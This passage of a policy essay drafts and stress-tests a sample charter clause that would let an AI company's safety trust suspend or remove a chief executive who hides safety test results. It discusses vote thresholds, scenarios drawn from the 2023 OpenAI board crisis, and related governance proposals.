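A charter could add quicker consequences. If an independent reviewer found that members of the override body had knowingly used false evidence or hidden a personal interest, they would lose their seats, repay their fees for the year and never hold office at the company again. The company would stop paying their legal costs unless a court later cleared them. The same penalties should apply to a chief executive who destroyed evidence and to directors who knowingly helped.

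Trustees should face no penalty for being wrong. Those who acted on a plausible test result that later proved faulty have done their job, and if they feared ruin for an honest mistake, they would wait until they were certain. By then the model might already be in use. Before any penalty applies, the reviewer should therefore have to hear from the accused trustees and find strong evidence that they were deliberately dishonest.

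A suspended chief executive who turns out to be innocent deserves compensation. Ackerman thinks a government should fully compensate the innocent people it detains in an emergency, because justice requires it and because of the incentives it creates. A company could likewise continue to pay a suspended leader, let their shares vest as usual, cover their reasonable legal costs and publish a correction as prominently as the accusation. If the company promised this in advance, an innocent leader would have less reason to campaign publicly against the suspension, and unsure directors would have less reason to delay it.

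## A sample clause tested on four cases

Suppose an AI company has a safety trust with five trustees and a board of seven directors, including the chief executive. The trust elects four of the directors, and shareholders elect the other three. The illustrative clause below, which is not in force anywhere, would give this trust an override power.

1. **Grounds.** The trust may act if the chief executive knowingly hid or falsified a test result that the safety schedule covers, lied about a safety review, defied a written order to halt a release or training run, or broke the safety framework in a way that exposed people to serious harm. If four trustees agree, it may also act on other deliberate conduct that puts many lives at risk.
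2. **Starting a case.** Anyone may send evidence to the trust, and any trustee may open a case. The case closes after 14 days unless the trust has suspended the chief executive. While it is open, nobody may delete relevant records, the trust may not replace directors, and shareholders may not use a failsafe.
3. **Votes.** Three trustees may suspend the chief executive, and four directors may remove them. The accused, the accuser, their close relatives and people who report to the accused may not vote. The number of votes needed stays the same when someone cannot vote. The board keeps its ordinary power to dismiss the chief executive.
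4. **Suspension.** The trust must first hear from a firsthand witness. The suspension is paid and lasts 14 days. The directors may extend it three times, by 30 days each. The first two extensions need four votes and the third needs five.
5. **Interim leader.** Each year the chief executive nominates three people, and the trust chooses one as interim leader and another as a reserve. The interim leader may restrict a model but may not release a more capable one, sell the company or change its charter.
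6. **Published reasons.** Within 24 hours of a suspension, the trust publishes the ground, the interim leader's name and the date of the next vote.
7. **Review.** Within 48 hours, a retired judge chosen in advance rules on whether the trust followed this clause and had some evidence for its ground. If it did not, the suspension ends. Outside investigators report within 90 days. The directors may then remove the chief executive if they find the ground more likely than not to be true, on evidence from two independent sources.
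8. **Sunset.** If the suspension runs out before the directors vote for removal, the chief executive returns. Any model in dispute stays restricted until outside evaluators clear it.
9. **Ban.** Nobody who proposes or votes for a suspension or removal under this clause may become chief executive or interim leader for three years. Witnesses may not become interim leader but may compete for the permanent job.

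| Number | Why this number |
|---|---|
| One trustee to open a case | Records need protecting quickly, and an open case does not take away any of the chief executive's powers. |
| Three trustees to suspend | This is a majority of the trust, so no minority faction can suspend anyone. |
| Four trustees for the general ground | The vaguest ground is the easiest to abuse. |
| Four directors to remove or extend | The trust's four appointees can reach this number together, but one doubter among them can force them to seek other support. |
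| One firsthand witness | Trustees can usually reach one within hours, while waiting for more could delay an urgent suspension. |
| 14 days for a case or first suspension | Two weeks is long enough to interview the main witnesses and short enough to limit the harm of a mistake. |
| Three extensions of 30 days | They bring the total to 104 days, a week more than Market Basket's investigators took. |
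| Five directors for the third extension | After 74 days, the evidence should be able to persuade one more person. |
| Three nominees | The trust gets a choice, and the chief executive can avoid naming a rival. |
| 24 hours for reasons | Staff will hear the chief executive's version on the first day. |
| 48 hours for the judge | After a suspension on a Friday, staff would have a ruling before work on Monday. |
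| 90 days for investigators | The directors then have 14 days to hear the chief executive's answer. |
| Two independent sources | One forged document or mistaken witness should not end someone's career. |
| Three years for the ban | Few people would plot to get a job they could not take for that long. |

### What others have proposed

Nobody appears to have published a model clause for removing an AI company's leaders over safety. The closest proposal is for pausing a model. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) covers a hypothetical US government project to build artificial general intelligence. Any technical employee who suspected an extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run by telling one designated person. The employee might then have an hour to justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior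 people, and the board would make the final decision.

The paper notes that someone could use this power for sabotage, and relies on senior approval to limit the damage. It also makes continuing harder than stopping, because its board would need a supermajority to let a model pass each checkpoint, such as the start of internal use. The sample clause, by contrast, makes a long suspension harder than reinstatement. This difference is reasonable, because an unnecessary pause mostly causes delay, whereas an unnecessary suspension can change who runs the company.

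Other proposals would strengthen oversight of a chief executive. Fan and Nguyen want the law to require a board committee of three independent AI safety experts, modelled on the audit committees of listed companies. The committee would recommend safety rules to the board and require regular audits, but Fan and Nguyen do not propose letting it remove anyone. Caputo would protect members of a company's safety teams from dismissal, have the board approve their appointments, and pay them from a fund that does not depend on the company's growth. These measures would work well alongside an override power because they would improve the evidence that reaches the trust.

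*How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) covers the choices a company makes in setting up such a board, including who should sit on it. It mentions that the ethics board at Axon, a police technology company, effectively ended after three years. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* urged officials to stop OpenAI's proposed restructuring and keep the nonprofit in control. That would have preserved a body with the power to dismiss the company's leaders, but it would not have settled when that body should use the power.

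Some existing rules are relevant to parts of the clause. Fried and Reiter report that a committee of OpenAI's Foundation can block any of the business's actions "relating to safety and security". This power seems broader than one over releases, but a committee that can only block actions cannot replace the person who keeps proposing them. The lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust wrote in 2023, on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that the supermajority needed for the failsafe would grow over time, reasoning that commitment would matter more as the technology grew more powerful. The sample clause suspends the failsafe only while a case is open, so investors could still abolish the trust afterwards.

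### The evidence from 2023

If the trustees received the evidence that OpenAI's directors had about Sam Altman, one trustee could open a case the same day. Most of Ilya Sutskever's memo would not support it, because undermining executives and setting them against one another are not grounds under the clause. The alleged lie about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review would be a ground if it was deliberate.

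Mira Murati could serve as the firsthand witness, since Altman had allegedly lied to her. The trustees could therefore suspend him without calling Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly cited. They should still call Kwon, because little of the case would remain if he confirmed Altman's account, and they would have a specific accusation to publish if he contradicted it.

If the trust had suspended Altman on Friday 17 November, the judge would have ruled by Sunday, before employees sent their letter on Monday. Someone who had already agreed to serve would have been running the company, and staff would have known the date of the next vote. They might still have revolted, but the trust would have been asking them to wait two weeks rather than accept a dismissal.

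The case would probably stall when investigators looked for a second source. Much of the memo came from Murati, and several of the people who distrusted Altman had relied on one another's accounts. If the investigators found no independent evidence, he would return. The main risk is leaving a dishonest leader in place, because a pattern of small deceptions can destroy a board's trust even if no single deception meets the test. The directors could still dismiss him under their ordinary power.

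### A rival who wants the job

The company's president wants to replace the chief executive and has the support of two trustees and three directors. A required test result reaches the trust nine days late, and the president calls this concealment.

An allied trustee can open a case, but the engineer responsible for the report says she forgot to send it and that nobody told her to wait. A third trustee believes her. The case closes after 14 days, and the chief executive never leaves the job. Even if the president had won, the ban would have barred the president from taking the job for three years.

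A more careful plotter could get around the ban. The president could stay out of the case and emerge later as a compromise candidate. If the faction won over a fourth director, it could ignore the clause, dismiss the chief executive under the board's ordinary power and appoint the president immediately. A better draft would extend the ban to any dismissal within a year of a case, although this might sometimes exclude the best successor.

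The faction could also open a new case every two weeks to keep the trust from replacing directors, so the clause should forbid a second case based on the same evidence. The main danger here is a wrongful suspension. A good forgery might fool the third trustee and perhaps the judge, who checks only that there is some evidence. Two weeks without a chief executive could then ruin a product launch or a negotiation.

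### A hidden test result and one witness

An engineer finds that a new model gives usable help with designing a pathogen. The chief executive tells her to delete the result and sends the trust a report that omits it. She tells a trustee what happened.

Her testimony is firsthand, so three trustees can suspend the chief executive that day, and the interim leader can restrict the model immediately. But one employee's word is not enough to remove the chief executive permanently. Her colleagues may be afraid to support her, particularly if the chief executive appoints the safety team. Investigators may need weeks to recover the deleted result from a backup. If they never find it, the chief executive returns, and the outside evaluators who test the model become the public's main protection.

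The clause therefore risks reinstating a guilty leader. The obvious remedy is to make it easier for other witnesses to speak. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* recommends borrowing from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews technical disagreements and employees can stay anonymous by having someone represent them. An AI company could let a representative open the case, but the trustees should question the engineer herself before suspending anyone.

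Her legal protection also matters. US law protects government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The paper points out that such a danger may be hard to prove for AI, because experts disagree about the risks. It cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. A charter could adopt that wording for everyone at the company.

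### A chief executive who acts first

Four directors are preparing to dismiss the chief executive, who has two allies on the board. He finds out and tells the trust that two of the four have leaked details of a dangerous model to a competitor. He asks the trust to suspend those two under the clause.

The trust can't use the clause to remove directors, because the clause applies only to the chief executive. But it can use its ordinary power to replace the directors it elected, unless a case against him is already open. The outcome therefore depends on who goes to the trust first. If the directors accuse him first, they keep their seats while the trustees investigate, but if he gets there first, the trust might replace them before they can vote.

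He would not choose the new directors, so this is less dangerous than letting him suspend people himself. The trust could still mistakenly remove honest directors on his word, so it should hear from them before acting and ask why he is reporting the leak now. It could also mistakenly leave the directors in place. If the leak was real, directors who opened a weak case against him could keep their seats for another two weeks.

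### Changing one rule at a time

The votes and dates in the table are invented. Three trustees believe the evidence from 2023 and the engineer, but only two support the president. When the chief executive accuses the directors, three trustees believe him. Exactly four directors vote to extend the suspensions in the 2023 and hidden-result cases. In the hidden-result case, investigators recover the deleted result on day 60.

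| Rule | Evidence from 2023 | Rival wants the job | Hidden test result | Chief executive acts first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As drafted | Suspended; returns on day 74 without a second source | Stays | Suspended; removed after day 60 | The trust cannot suspend directors |
| Two trustees can suspend | No change | Wrongly suspended for 14 days | No change | No change |
| Four trustees must agree to suspend | Stays | Stays | Stays, with time to hide more | No change |
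| Every extension needs five directors | Returns on day 14 | Stays | Returns on day 14 | No change |
| Only one extension | Returns on day 44 without a second source | Stays | Returns on day 44, before investigators find the proof | No change |
| The clause also covers directors | No change | No change | No change | The trust can suspend the accused directors |

Directors can also hide a danger, so there is a fairness argument for covering them, but the chief executive could then use the clause against his opponents on the board. If four directors opposed him and two supported him, getting just one opponent suspended would produce a three-to-three tie, counting his own vote. With a tie-break like the one *loops* found in Anthropic's earlier charter, that could give him control of the board's ordinary business.

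The votes in the table could have gone differently, so the suspension threshold should also be checked more generally. If each trustee independently judges correctly 80% of the time, a two-vote threshold would lead to suspension in 99% of real emergencies and 26% of false ones. A three-vote threshold would do so in 94% of real emergencies and 6% of false ones, and a four-vote threshold in 74% and 0.7%. Three votes seems the best choice for a short, paid suspension.

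Removal is more sensitive to who is allowed to vote. The chief executive cannot vote, so four of the other six directors must agree. On the same assumptions, and ignoring the extra evidence that investigators would find, the trust and the board together would remove the leader in 85% of real emergencies and 0.1% of false ones. At Anthropic, Daniela Amodei also could not vote on removing her brother, so four of five directors would have to agree, and the figure for real emergencies would fall to 69%. Requiring only three votes in that situation would raise the figure to 89%, with wrongful removals still at only about 0.3%. A company with relatives on its board should lower its requirement in this way.

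### What no clause can fix

**Founders' votes.** A founder with a majority of the votes can usually stop a company from adopting an override power. At Anthropic, the founders' control does not depend on how much of the company they own. Lichtenberg explains that each founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the controlling vote. The sample clause requires five votes for the third extension, so the founders could also block it by filling their three board seats with directors who would vote together.

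Anthropic described its founders in its filing as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to KSL. This may be true, and founders might resist investors who wanted to remove a careful chief executive. But trustees would most need an override power when they disagreed with a founder about safety.

Powerful people can also try to change the rules later. Fried told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement. A charter can require the trust's consent to any amendment, but it cannot stop people from pressuring the trustees to agree.

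**Staff will not work for the successor.** A clause cannot make staff stay, but it can give them reasons to wait and provide for a successor they know.

Removing a reckless chief executive can make the public less safe, even if the removal is never reversed, because the best researchers might follow him to a new company with no override body. Trustees should therefore consider where the staff would go, as well as whether the accusation is true.

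**A competitor that does not stop.** Suppose the trust removes the chief executive who hid the pathogen result, and the successor withdraws the model. If another company releases an equally dangerous model a month later, the public has gained a month. Directors who expect this may decide withdrawal is pointless. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, Anthropic's safety policy in 2025 explicitly allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it.

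The law professor Roberto Tallarita drew a similar conclusion in 2023. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) quotes him as writing that even the most creative innovations in corporate governance "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks". A government can set the same limits for every company it regulates, but it would still need agreements with other governments to restrain developers abroad.
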